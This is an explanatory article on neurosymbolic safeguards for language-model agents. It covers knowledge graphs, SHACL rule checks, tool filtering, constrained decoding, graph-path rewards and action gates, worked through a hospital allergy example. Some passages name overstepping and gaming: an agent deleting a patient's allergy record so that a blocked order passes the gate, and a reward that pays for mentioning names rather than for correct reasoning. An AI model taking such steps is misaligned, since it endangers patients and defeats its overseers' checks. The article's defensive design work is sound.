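# Neurosymbolic safeguards for generative AI: knowledge graphs as controllers and sources of policy

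## Knowledge graphs, rules and generative models

A neurosymbolic safeguard combines a generative AI model with explicit facts and rules that guide the model's output or control which of its proposed actions are allowed. Developers often store the facts, and sometimes the rules, in a knowledge graph, which represents facts as links between named things. Researchers have proposed such combinations mainly for work in which a system must comply with written rules, as in medicine, law and manufacturing.

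A generative model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and uses them to produce new text, images or code. Large language models, the kind at issue here, produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. What a model learns in training, called its parametric knowledge, is spread across billions of numerical weights, so there is no single entry to look up and correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model with added tools, such as a web browser, a memory or control of a computer, and software that lets it plan and pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. To act, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to use with it. For example, a call might submit a medication order with amoxicillin as the drug and Ana as the patient. Ordinary software reads the call and carries it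 out. A safeguard can be placed between the model and this software. A gate is a check that every proposed action or output must pass before it takes effect.

### A small graph and its rules

The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back at least to 1972, but its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced a product of that name. Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination*, trace the product to Freebase, a community database that Google acquired in 2010. Researchers still dispute the definition. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, broadly define a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes for things and edges for the relations between them.

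Suppose a hospital's graph contains these four facts:

- Order 7, for patient, Ana
- Order 7, prescribes, amoxicillin
- Ana, allergic to, penicillins
- amoxicillin, member of, penicillins

Each line is a triple, made of a subject, a relation and an object. Triples record particular facts. General statements, such as Hogan and colleagues' example "all capitals are cities", need the more expressive language of an ontology, which defines the kinds of things and relations a graph may contain and the rules that hold among them. The hospital's ontology would define patients, orders, drugs and drug groups, and declare that "prescribes" runs from an order to a drug. It could also include the rule that an order conflicts with its patient's allergy whenever it prescribes a drug from a group to which that patient is allergic. A reasoner, a program that applies such rules by a fixed procedure, can then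 add a triple that nobody entered: Order 7, conflicts with allergy of, Ana. The facts, rules and reasoner together make up the symbolic component of a system, as opposed to the neural network.

An ontology does little to catch bad data, because its definitions mainly add facts. If a clerk types "Order 7, prescribes, Ana" by mistake, the reasoner infers from the definition of "prescribes" that Ana is a drug. It reports an error only if the ontology also states that nothing can be both a patient and a drug.

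SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for catching such errors. A SHACL rule, called a shape, has a target that selects the nodes to check and constraints that those nodes must meet. A shape for the hospital might target every order and require exactly one patient and at least one drug, with each drug explicitly typed as a drug. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft that will succeed the 2017 version still in force, describes how a processor takes the data and the shapes, tests each targeted node against each constraint, and returns a validation report that lists the failures. Each failure has a severity, which whoever writes the shape can set at levels from a trace message to a violation. Shapes are also triples, so the rules can be kept in the same kind of store as the facts.

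A clean report shows at most that the triples meet the conditions, not that they are true. The processor may also never have checked the node in question. A shape that targets "every order" selects nodes by their type, so it misses an order that isn't labelled as one, and the data passes. W3C therefore expects the data to include the links between classes and their subclasses, which the processor needs to find every node a shape should cover.

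### When a fact is missing

If the triple about Ana's allergy were missing, she might have no allergy, or nobody might have asked her. Under the closed-world assumption, usual in classical databases, the graph counts as a complete description, so a missing fact is false and Ana has no allergy. Under the open-world assumption, the missing fact is unknown. Hogan and colleagues consider the open-world assumption the better default for large and incomplete graphs. They also describe a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats only certain portions of the graph as complete. In their example, a tourist board that is certain of its flight data can answer "no" when asked about a flight that the graph lacks, and treat other missing facts as unknown.

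Whether a safeguard passes Ana's order depends on what it must prove as well as on which assumption it uses. A gate that blocks an order only on a proven conflict will pass hers under either assumption, because neither yields a conflict. A gate that requires proof of no conflict will pass the order under the closed-world assumption and hold it under the open-world one. A shape can avoid the problem by requiring every patient to have at least one allergy entry, with "none known" as a permitted value. The missing entry then appears as a failure in the report, and someone has to ask Ana about her allergies.

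Recent work on agents gives a separate verdict to actions that depend on facts not yet established. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology of actions and their preconditions to classify each proposed tool call as ready, waiting or forbidden. A call is ready if the system has verified every fact the action requires. If a fact is still unverified, the call waits, and the agent may propose a further step to establish it, which must pass the same check. Calls outside what the user authorised are forbidden. Xiong and colleagues contrast this with defences that can only admit or reject a call, which must either allow an action whose preconditions nobody has checked or abandon a task when one more step could have made it possible to complete.

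### Neurosymbolic AI

These safeguards belong to the wider field of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn from examples with symbolic methods that apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) give the usual argument for combining the two in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*. Neural networks can process messy text, sound and images, but it is hard to trace how they reach an answer. Symbolic systems are easy to inspect, but they are rigid, depend on rules written by people and cannot interpret a raw photograph.

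The idea of combining neural networks with symbolic logic dates back to the 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts that introduced artificial neurons and presented them as a "logical calculus". After AI became a discipline in the 1950s, the symbolic and neural camps separated, each with its own conferences and journals. Workshops on reuniting them began in the 1990s. In a 2019 debate in Montreal, Gary Marcus doubted that a single uniform architecture could handle abstraction and reasoning, while Yoshua Bengio held that step-by-step reasoning was possible within deep learning. The debate drew fresh attention to hybrids, and the false statements of large language models later drew much more.

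The scope of neurosymbolic AI is unsettled. In *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the record of a July 2025 seminar, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues list several open questions about it, including whether a language model that merely retrieves material from a graph before it answers should count as neurosymbolic. In *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) note that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and propose defining neurosymbolic inference as computing an integral over the product of a logic function and a belief function.

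In a simple case, the integral is a sum. Suppose a network reads a handwritten order for Ana and gives a probability of 0.9 to "amoxicillin" and 0.1 to "amantadine", an antiviral drug. These probabilities are the belief function. The logic function is 1 if the drug conflicts with her penicillin allergy and 0 if it does not. The result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the probability of a conflict. The rule is exact, and all of the uncertainty comes from reading the handwriting. Grounding means deciding from text or sensor data whether a term in a rule applies to a particular case. A system that applies written rules to a language model's output has to do this.

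### The proposal to put policy into the graph

Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, extended the case for knowledge graphs from facts to policy, meaning rules for what a system must, may or must not do. Their article appeared amid calls to hold back further releases of generative models. They proposed that developers encode guidelines, policy and regulation in extended knowledge graphs to obtain explanations, accountability, audits and safety. These graphs would hold workflows, constraints and process structures as well as facts and their schema. Sheth and colleagues prefer graphs to static logical formulas because graphs are easier to update and already have established standards and efficient query software. They present this as something they believe is possible, and the article includes no worked example of encoding an actual regulation.

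The article devotes more space to classifying neurosymbolic methods into two families. Methods in the first compress symbolic knowledge into numerical form so that the network can use it internally. Methods in the second extract information from the network, map it to explicit symbols and reason over those symbols. Sheth and colleagues split each family in two and rate the four resulting categories low, medium or high on several scales. The two scales that matter most for safety are how well users can follow an explanation of the output and how well developers can impose the constraints of a particular field.

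| Method | How it works | Explanation for users | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed knowledge graph | The graph becomes vectors, or a mask that alters the correlations inside the network | Low | Medium |
| Compressed logic | Logical formulas become matrices or tensors | Low | Low |
| Lifting, loosely coupled | A language model splits up a request and passes the parts to symbolic tools, such as a calculator or a fact search | Medium | Medium |
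| Lifting, closely coupled | Trainable functions map raw data to named concepts, and constraints on those concepts limit the generated text | High | High |

The ratings are the three researchers' own judgements, and the reasons behind them are more useful. The only measurement supporting the bottom row is expert satisfaction with a mental-health assistant. Compressing the graph loses part of its meaning, and in a network with many layers it is hard to tell whether a constraint introduced at one point survives to the output. Loose coupling keeps the symbols intact but relies on the language model to interpret the request correctly. Developers often state the constraints in the prompt, so these also depend on the model's interpretation.

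This difference determines what kind of assurance a safeguard can provide. Hitzler and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a safety condition it must never violate. Engineers can write the condition into the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, which makes the car more likely to comply. Or they can enforce it in a final reasoning layer, which guarantees compliance. But the guarantee holds only if the layer receives correct symbols. If the camera system reports an empty road when a pedestrian is crossing, the layer will apply its rule correctly and let the car drive on. Closely coupled systems have the same problem, because the functions that map raw data to concepts are learned.

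### Three roles for a graph

A knowledge graph in a safeguard may serve as a reference, a controller or a policy source. Published systems often mix these roles, which makes it easy to overstate what the graph contributes.

As a reference, the graph supplies facts. In context injection, software looks up the triples about Ana and adds them to the model's input before it drafts an order. The model may use the triples well, but it may also misread or ignore them, and nothing then stops the order. GraphRAG, a family of techniques that retrieve material from a graph to support a model's answers, uses the graph in this way.

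As a controller, the graph limits or directs what the model does. The order goes to a gate, a reasoner derives the conflict with Ana's allergy, and the gate blocks the order before it reaches the pharmacy. This works whether or not the model understood the triples. A reasoner can also control text by discarding generated statements that contradict the ontology.

As a policy source, the graph holds the rules that a check applies. The hospital's requirement that every patient have an allergy entry might be a shape in the graph. Staff could then change the requirement by editing the shape, without retraining the model or rewriting the program that runs the check. Ibáñez and colleagues describe the same arrangement in data protection, where automated compliance checks use machine-readable policies that state the legal requirements for processing personal data.

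A graph's role cannot be inferred from its subject matter. *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (2026) presents a system that builds graphs from AI governance documents and retrieves parts of them to help language models answer compliance questions. These graphs contain policy, but the model uses them only as a reference for its reasoning, and no gate enforces their rules. Conversely, a gate may enforce rules written in ordinary program code and consult a graph only for, for example, facts about drugs and allergies.

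### What "safer" can mean

When people claim that a safeguard makes a model "safer", they can mean at least three things. One is that the model makes fewer false statements. A knowledge graph used as a reference is mainly meant to reduce hallucination, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the generation of citations, biographies or facts that do not exist.

Safeguards can also be judged by how often rules are broken, usually measured as the violation rate, the share of test runs in which at least one stated rule is broken. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for symbolic rules on this basis, distinguishing neural guardrails, which are inductive, from symbolic ones, which are deductive. Because language models are probabilistic, neural methods can make a violation less likely but cannot rule it out. Conventional software engineering can guarantee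 that particular requirements are met, through access control, input checks and limits on where sensitive data may flow. None of these needs a knowledge graph. Each covers only a certain class of requirement, and the paper leaves open how many of the requirements that arise in practice they can cover together.

The last sense, and the one most readers will assume, is less harm to people. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can do harm directly, for example by hacking a website. An agent that breaks a rule can therefore harm people in fewer steps, which strengthens the case for gates on agents' actions.

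Even in Ana's case, a system can satisfy one of the three senses but not another. The model may falsely state that amoxicillin is not a penicillin, yet no rule is broken if the gate still stops the order. A patient can also be harmed when the system follows all its rules, because a rule about allergies does not prevent a tenfold overdose. How well a low violation rate indicates low harm depends on coverage, the share of the relevant harms that the written rules address, and on the harm caused by refusals. A gate that blocks every order has a violation rate of zero but leaves patients with infections untreated.

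### Three claims about what helps

Arguments for graph-based safeguards tend to conflate three claims: that enforcing rules helps, that the information in the graph helps, and that representing this information as a graph helps. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and testing each one requires a different experiment.

An experimenter can test whether enforcement helps by keeping the model and its prompt the same and switching the check on and off. Better results with the check on support using checks of that kind, but they don't support using graphs if a few lines of ordinary code could have expressed the same rules.

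To test whether the information helps, the experimenter compares a model that receives the facts with one that relies on its parametric knowledge. The benefit should shrink as models improve, at least for public facts such as amoxicillin's drug group. General training will not supply private facts such as Ana's allergy, so a system has to get them from a record.

The claim about form is the hardest to establish, because it needs a content-matched control, meaning a system that receives the same information in another form, such as plain sentences or a table. The graph form helps the software that queries it, since programs can follow links over any number of steps. It also helps the people who maintain it, because, as Hogan and colleagues stress, they can add new sorts of fact without redesigning the whole database. But a language model that reads a dozen triples in its prompt may gain nothing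 over one that reads the same facts as prose.

In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, adding a graph improved the answers of all five models tested, by up to 0.13 on F1, a measure of overlap with reference answers, and by up to 0.55 on a score assigned by another language model. This gain supports the claim about information, but it doesn't show whether the same passages in ordinary prose would have helped as much. Two other results are evidence against giving formal structure much credit. An ontology generated by a language model did as well as or better than a formal schema derived from standards, and models below a certain level of capability gave worse answers when they had to navigate the graph themselves.

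## Using a graph to steer what a model reads and writes

Developers can use a knowledge graph to steer a language model before, during or after it writes. In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) sort these options by what the symbolic component acts on. Input constraints determine what the model receives before it starts, such as facts and a list of tools. Process constraints intervene while an agent works, for instance by holding a sensitive step until a person approves it. Output constraints check finished text against the definitions in the ontology. The distinction comes from their work on FAOS, a business platform with more than 650 agents for 22 industries.

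Context injection and tool filtering act on the model's inputs. Constrained decoding limits which words the model can choose as it writes, and graph-based rewards shape the model during training. None of these four methods checks the finished output.

### Choosing facts for the prompt

Context injection starts by choosing facts from the graph. Software finds the things named in the request and follows their links outward for a set number of steps, called hops. From Order 7, one hop reaches Ana and amoxicillin. Her allergy and the drug's group are both two hops away, so a limit of one hop would leave out the only facts that reveal the conflict. But if everything in the graph has ten links, a limit of three hops produces about a thousand paths, most of them irrelevant. Some systems therefore weigh relevance against size. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu,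 Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called G-Retriever, which treats the choice as an optimisation problem and looks for a connected piece of the graph that holds as much relevant material as possible for the number of links it keeps.

The software then writes the chosen triples as text, such as "Ana is allergic to penicillins", and cuts it to fit a length limit. FAOS first loads the ontology for the customer's industry, adds the customer's own changes and selects material from three layers. The role layer describes how someone in a particular job makes decisions, which figures they watch, how they write and what they may approve. The domain layer has the industry's terms, measures and regulations. The interaction layer records who hands work to whom, who must approve a decision and where difficult cases go. FAOS prioritizes the layers in that order and has a default limit of 2,000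 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

The approval chains are therefore the first thing to be cut when the text is too long. This could realistically happen, since the three layers ran to between 2,800 and 3,200 tokens in the versions that Tuan and Sanyal tested. Cutting the approval chains first seems wrong for a safeguard, because the rule that a second pharmacist must approve an order matters more than the style in which a pharmacist writes.

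Context injection rules out very little, because the model can still ignore the text it receives. Its strongest effect comes from what the software leaves out, since a model cannot disclose a private record it never received. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) applies this by giving each agent only the data its work requires.

The text can also go out of date during a long task. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a notice meant for a facility's current operator goes to the previous operator if a saved plan still names that company. More text is not always better. In a 1,800-run experiment by Tuan and Sanyal, injected definitions lowered scores on some well-known insurance terms.

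### Choosing which tools an agent sees

An agent normally receives a list of tools with a description of each. Tool filtering shortens this list, so an agent that answers questions about prescriptions might get a tool for looking up orders but none for submitting them. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives each program only the authority its job requires. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority and argues that an agent should see a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and someone has authorised its use.

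Shortening the list of tools is a firm limit only if the software that carries out tool calls also refuses tools that are not on the list. Otherwise the model may still generate an unlisted tool's name and call it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes enforcing this limit with ordinary role-based permissions, without a graph. An agent in a data-reader role cannot call a tool that writes data or sends messages, even if its plan mistakenly includes one.

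An ontology can add a systematic way to draw up the permissions. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, the designer lists every process in the ontology, groups related processes and defines a role for each group, with access to the data that those processes use. Narrow roles limit the damage that one faulty step can do. The agents cannot change the data directly, because a separate component makes all the changes.

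FAOS, which has more than 600 registered tools, uses its ontology in two ways. It sets a minimum quality score for each field, with higher minimums for regulated fields such as healthcare. A tool that serves several fields must meet the strictest of their minimums. FAOS then ranks the remaining tools by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × text match + w₂ × domain match + w₃ × capability match + w₄ × role match

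The domain match comes from the ontology's hierarchy, where card networks are a branch of payments, within financial technology. For a request about card networks, a tool labelled "card networks" scores 1, a tool labelled "payments" scores 0.5 and a healthcare tool scores 0.

This ranking excludes nothing by itself. If all four parts run from 0 to 1 and count equally, a tool from an unrelated field that perfectly fits the wording and the capability scores 0.5, the same as a tool that perfectly fits only the domain and the role. Liu and colleagues make the general point that scoring, filtering, masking and gating restrict a system in different ways, and that none of them checks whether an action is correct or authorised.

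The quality minimum excludes some tools, but a well-made tool for deleting patient records would pass it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* finds that earlier research on which tools to show an agent also didn't account for how dangerous the tools were.

Even a perfect filter doesn't control how an agent uses the tools it keeps. A prescribing agent needs a tool for submitting orders, and it can use that tool to order amoxicillin for Ana. Developers can also build the ontology's conditions into the tools themselves. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (2026), one agent reads an ontology and generates tools that contain validation code. A second agent then uses these tools to turn scientific papers into graph entries. A hospital tool made this way could refuse an order that has a patient's name in the drug field. To refuse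 amoxicillin for Ana, it would have to check her record when the agent calls it, which would make it a gate.

### Limiting the next word

At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software chooses one token. In constrained decoding, the software first sets the probability of some tokens to zero.

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this to keep a model's stated reasoning inside a knowledge graph. The software finds the things a question names, collects every path of up to two hops from them and writes each path as a line of text. It stores these lines in a prefix tree, where lines share a branch until they differ. The software can then look up which tokens may come next at any point in a half-written path.

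A small language model writes the path under this constraint. The probability of a path w, given a question q, becomes

P(w | q) = ∏ᵢ P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) × C(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

Here wᵢ is the i-th token of the path, and P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) is the model's own probability for it, given the question and the preceding tokens. C is 1 if the tokens up to and including wᵢ begin at least one stored path, and 0 otherwise. The symbol ∏ means the terms for all the tokens are multiplied together, so a single zero gives the whole path a probability of zero.

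Suppose the hospital's graph also records that amoxicillin treats ear infections, and someone asks whether Ana may take it. The model has written "amoxicillin" and must now choose a relation. For simplicity, assume each relation is one token.

| Candidate | Model's probability | C | Product | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| causes | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
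| member of | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

"Causes" is no longer an option because the graph has no triple that begins "amoxicillin, causes", even though amoxicillin does cause rashes in some people. The most likely continuation is now "treats ear infections", which is in the graph and true but irrelevant to Ana's allergy.

Programs usually work with logarithms and set an invalid token's value to minus infinity. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes this for systems that retrieve items from a catalogue, where the tree holds item codes. Whoever builds the tree can leave out items that are too old. The same step would keep expired facts out of a model's reasoning if someone knew which facts had expired.

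Once the path is complete, the software lifts the constraint and the small model writes a provisional answer. Luo and colleagues pass the ten most probable pairs of path and answer to a larger general model, which writes the final answer, also without constraint, so the graph controls only the stated reasoning.

The main tests were WebQSP and CWQ, two sets of questions about facts in Freebase, with the more complex questions in CWQ. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the predictions include at least one correct answer. With ChatGPT as the general model, the system reached a hit rate of 92.6% on WebQSP, against 90.7% for the best earlier method. With GPT-4o-mini it reached 75.8% on CWQ, against 69.5%. Its lead was smaller on F1, which also counts wrong and missing answers, at 0.6 points on WebQSP and 1.3 on CWQ. All of these models are now old.

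With the constraint on, every path was in the graph by construction. On CWQ, the harder test, removing the constraint barely changed the hit rate, but only 48.1% of the correct answers then came with a path that existed in the graph. On WebQSP, removing it lowered both the hit rate and the share of correct answers with a path in the graph. In one example, the unconstrained model was asked where the American footballer JaMarcus Russell is from, wrote a path that ended in Tampa, and then gave the correct answer, Mobile. This is a concern for anyone who plans to use the paths for audits, because if a model gives the same answer with a false path as with a true one, a true path is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

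Training made a much larger difference. Luo and colleagues had fine-tuned the small model (trained it further) on about 210,000 examples of questions with suitable paths. With the constraint in place, the model's hit rate on WebQSP was 28% without fine-tuning and 93% with it. ChatGPT scored 59% with no graph, so the constrained model did worse than ChatGPT when it had not learned to pick relevant paths, even though the constraint guaranteed valid ones. The benefit was also small on 100 medical exam questions, where the system with its medical graph answered two more correctly than ChatGPT alone and four more than GPT-4o-mini alone.

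Some of the failures that Luo and colleagues report show that a valid path through the graph may not lead to the right answer. One question asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented. The system followed a valid path about her government positions and answered "Queensland" instead of South Brisbane. Another question asked who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*. The graph did not include the actor, and the system answered "Ken Barlow".

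The system can reach a correct answer through a path that does not prove it. When asked for the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, it named the right person by following a path from him to his child and then to the child's other parent, which does not establish a marriage. None of these tests measured harm, either. A true path about how two cleaning products react may help someone make a poisonous gas.

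### Rewarding graph paths in training

Developers can also use the graph to score a model's reasoning during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, trained a model this way on multiple-choice questions made from paths in a medical graph, each supplied with the correct option and the path that leads to it.

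Their program takes the names of the things on the path and computes coverage, the share of those names that appear in the model's written reasoning. The score for the path is

path score = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × H, 1.5)

where H is 1 if the reasoning mentions at least two of the names and 0 otherwise. The program reduces this score when the text is repetitive, then adds 0.1 for a correct answer or subtracts 1 for a wrong one.

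For example, the path "amoxicillin, member of, penicillins; penicillins, may cause, anaphylaxis" has three names. A model that mentions amoxicillin and penicillins has a coverage of 2/3 and a path score of 1.2 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 1.1. Its total is 1.2 if its answer is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. The program counts names and ignores the relations between them, so "amoxicillin is not a penicillin" gets the same score as "amoxicillin is a penicillin". A wrong answer that mentions all three names gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a correct answer that mentions none.

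In the main experiment, Kansal and Jha fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 19,660 questions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 5,000. They compared it with a model fine-tuned on all 24,660. On a separate set of 3,675 questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 83.62%, compared with 75.95% for the model that was only fine-tuned. The gains were largest on questions with paths of four and five hops, longer than any in training. The model also outscored GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading general models of the time. But the test questions came from the same graph as the training questions and the rewards, which gave Kansal and Jha's model an advantage over models not trained on that graph.

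The two researchers also tried different rewards on a smaller model, with 8 billion weights:

| Training of the smaller model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.86% |
| Then path score only | 79.29% |
| Then answer score only, with the heavier penalty for wrong answers | 79.54% |
| Then path score and that answer score | 82.20% |
| Then path score and an answer score without the penalty | 68.03% |
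| Then all the rewards they tried, including scores for style and similarity | 55.21% |

The answer score, which does not use the path, alone accounted for 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained. Adding the path score contributed the other 2.7. The graph also supplied the questions, so the 2.7 points do not measure its whole contribution. The outcome also depended heavily on technical choices. When Kansal and Jha let reinforcement learning adjust only a small set of added weights, accuracy was 66.75%, lower than with fine-tuning alone.

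A later paper from the same group, *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (Stephen and Jha, 2026), closes the most obvious loophole by giving the path score only when the answer is correct. It caps that score at 0.8, against 1 for the answer itself, and penalises very long responses, because a model can raise its coverage by writing until it happens to mention the right names. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), which makes fill-in-the-blank questions from a graph, also withholds credit for reasoning when the answer is wrong. None of these changes makes the program check what the reasoning says about the names.

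*RANGER* (2026) deals with that problem by having a language model judge whether the answer follows from the facts an agent has retrieved. The model can recognise a valid inference in unfamiliar wording, but it can also hallucinate, so the score no longer comes from a fixed procedure.

Rewards make some kinds of answer more likely but rule none out. After training, the model runs without the graph, so if a fact changes, editing the graph has no effect until someone retrains the model. A high score in training also doesn't ensure sound reasoning later. In one sample response that Kansal and Jha print from their finished model, the model chooses the correct option while stating that a 17-year-old patient is "not yet of childbearing age".

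Errors in the graph do less damage when its influence is weak. Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, compared hard constraints with rewards in a small simulated world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents were not language models. When the graph held all three of the facts that mattered, a mask that blocked irrelevant actions let the agent learn the task in every run. With only one of the three facts, the agent succeeded in 30% of runs, because the mask blocked actions it needed. With false facts, it never succeeded. When Syed used the same graph to provide extra reward instead, an agent given false facts learned about as fast as one with no graph.

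The extra reward did so little harm because of its form:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ measures how far the agent has got, s and s′ are the situations before and after a move, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent gets a bonus for progress and loses it if it retreats or when the run ends, so the bonuses cannot change which behaviour is best overall. The path scores for language models lack this property, since a model keeps any reward it gets for mentioning a name. Even with the safer form, a simpler learning algorithm did far worse than it did without the extra reward.

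### Constrained inputs, unchecked outputs

Tuan and Sanyal rank systems on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0 the model has no ontology. Level 1 adds context injection, level 2 tool filtering, and level 3 approval steps and referral to a supervisor. At level 4 the system checks outputs against the ontology, and at level 5 it also improves the ontology from experience. They place FAOS between levels 2 and 3. One of its components judges the quality of finished answers but does not compare them with the ontology. An agent can therefore receive a correct definition and write something that contradicts it, and the system will not detect the contradiction. Tuan and Sanyal call this asymmetric coupling and regard it as typical of business systems, though they examine only their own system in detail.

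They propose a validator to close the gap but have not built it. It would accept a response if the ontology defines every technical term in the response, the figures fall within the defined ranges, the handovers mentioned follow the recorded patterns and the regulations cited are on the list for that field. For regulated industries they add a logical test, under which a response is valid unless the ontology implies it is false.

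These conditions would need more work before anyone relied on them. The ranges in the domain layer include the healthy values for each measure, and if the validator used those healthy values, it would reject an accurate report that a hospital's readmission rate had become dangerously high. The logical test is too lenient because it blocks only proven conflicts, so it would pass amoxicillin for Ana if her allergy were missing from the record.

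Both tests also depend on grounding, since software must first turn free text into statements a reasoner can process. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that this translation is error-prone. A tool call needs much less translation, because the drug and the patient are already in separate fields.

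## Checking actions against a graph before they run

A tool call names the drug and the patient in separate fields, so a gate can work out how the action would change the graph and then test the result. *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)* (Vijay and Ethiraj, 2025) gives a complete algorithm for this. G-SPEC repairs faults in 5G mobile networks. A small language model trained on telecoms material proposes the repairs, a knowledge graph records the network's equipment and connections, and 88 SHACL shapes define the rules. The system broke none of these rules in 500 simulated faults.

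### Trying a plan on a copy

The algorithm takes a plan through these steps:

1. The software extracts the part of the graph that bears on the operator's request. The model reads it and writes a plan, which is a list of actions, along with its reasoning.
2. The software makes a working copy of the affected part of the graph.
3. It applies the first action to the copy and tests the copy against the rules.
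4. It confirms that everything the action names exists in the copy.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for each later action without resetting the copy, so each action faces the situation that the earlier ones would create.
6. If any test fails, it rejects the whole plan and returns the reason. Otherwise it carries out the actions in order, updating the real graph and adding to a log after each one.

Vijay and Ethiraj write the test for a single action as

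Verify(a, G) = true if G′ ⊨ P and targets(a) ⊆ V, otherwise false

Here a is the action, G is the current graph, and V is its set of nodes. G′ is the copy of G after the action, P is the set of rules, and targets(a) is the set of things named in the action. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⊆ means "is contained in".

The formula checks for the names in the graph before the action, while the step-by-step algorithm checks afterwards. If the simulation adds any unfamiliar name to the copy as a new node, the algorithm will find even an invented drug there. Checking before each action is safer, and using the copy as updated by earlier actions still allows a plan to register a new patient and then order a drug for her.

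Rejecting the whole plan prevents half-finished changes. If a plan stops a patient's current antibiotic and starts a new one, a gate that blocked only the second action would leave the patient without treatment. The execution stage lacks this protection because the actions run one at a time, and the algorithm has no step for undoing the first if the pharmacy's computer rejects the second. It also updates the graph with each action's simulated effect rather than its actual result, so a failed action can leave a false fact behind.

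### Ana's order

Before anyone orders anything, the hospital's graph contains two relevant facts:

- Ana, allergic to, penicillins
- amoxicillin, member of, penicillins

A doctor asks the assistant to treat Ana's ear infection, and it proposes Order 7, for amoxicillin. The gate adds three triples to its copy:

- Order 7, is a, order
- Order 7, for patient, Ana
- Order 7, prescribes, amoxicillin

The hospital's rule is that an order's drug must not belong to a group to which the patient is allergic. To test it, the gate follows two links from the order through the drug, and another two through the patient:

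- Order 7 → prescribes → amoxicillin → member of → penicillins
- Order 7 → for patient → Ana → allergic to → penicillins

Both paths end at penicillins, so the order breaks the rule. The gate discards the copy, blocks the order from reaching the pharmacy, and returns a message such as "Policy violation: amoxicillin is a penicillin, and Ana is allergic to penicillins".

G-SPEC's algorithm stops after rejecting an action. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) describes a possible next step in a design for quality control in drug manufacturing, where the software tells the model which constraint it broke and prompts it again. With this step added, Ana's assistant might propose azithromycin, which belongs to another drug group, and the new order would go through the same check.

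A violation shows that something is wrong, but not which fact to change. *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar rule to synthetic records with planted errors. The rule is that no patient should take a medication containing an ingredient they are allergic to. When the planted error is a false allergy, the correct repair is to delete that allergy from the record.

An agent with access to allergy records could misuse this repair by proposing a plan that deletes Ana's allergy and then orders amoxicillin. The copy would satisfy the allergy rule after both steps. A rule about the resulting state cannot catch this, so the hospital has to withhold the deletion tool from the agent or require a clinician to approve each deletion.

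### A brand name with no drug group

Now suppose the assistant orders Augmentin, a brand that combines amoxicillin with clavulanic acid. The graph lists Augmentin as a product in stock but doesn't link it to any drug group. The order passes the name check because Augmentin is in the graph. But the allergy rule has no drug group to compare with Ana's allergy, so it detects no conflict, and Ana gets a penicillin.

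A second shape can close this gap by requiring every ordered drug to belong to at least one group. W3C's SHACL standard lets a shape target every object of a given relation, so this shape can check everything that an order "prescribes", even a product that nobody has labelled as a drug. The gate now rejects the order because Augmentin has no group, and a pharmacist can add the missing link.

It is easy to attach this requirement to the wrong node. If the shape requires each order to reach at least one group through its drugs, an order for Augmentin and paracetamol will pass, because paracetamol's group meets the minimum. W3C's own document has an example of this mistake. It describes a shape as requiring an email address for everyone a person knows, but the shape as written requires only one acquaintance with an address.

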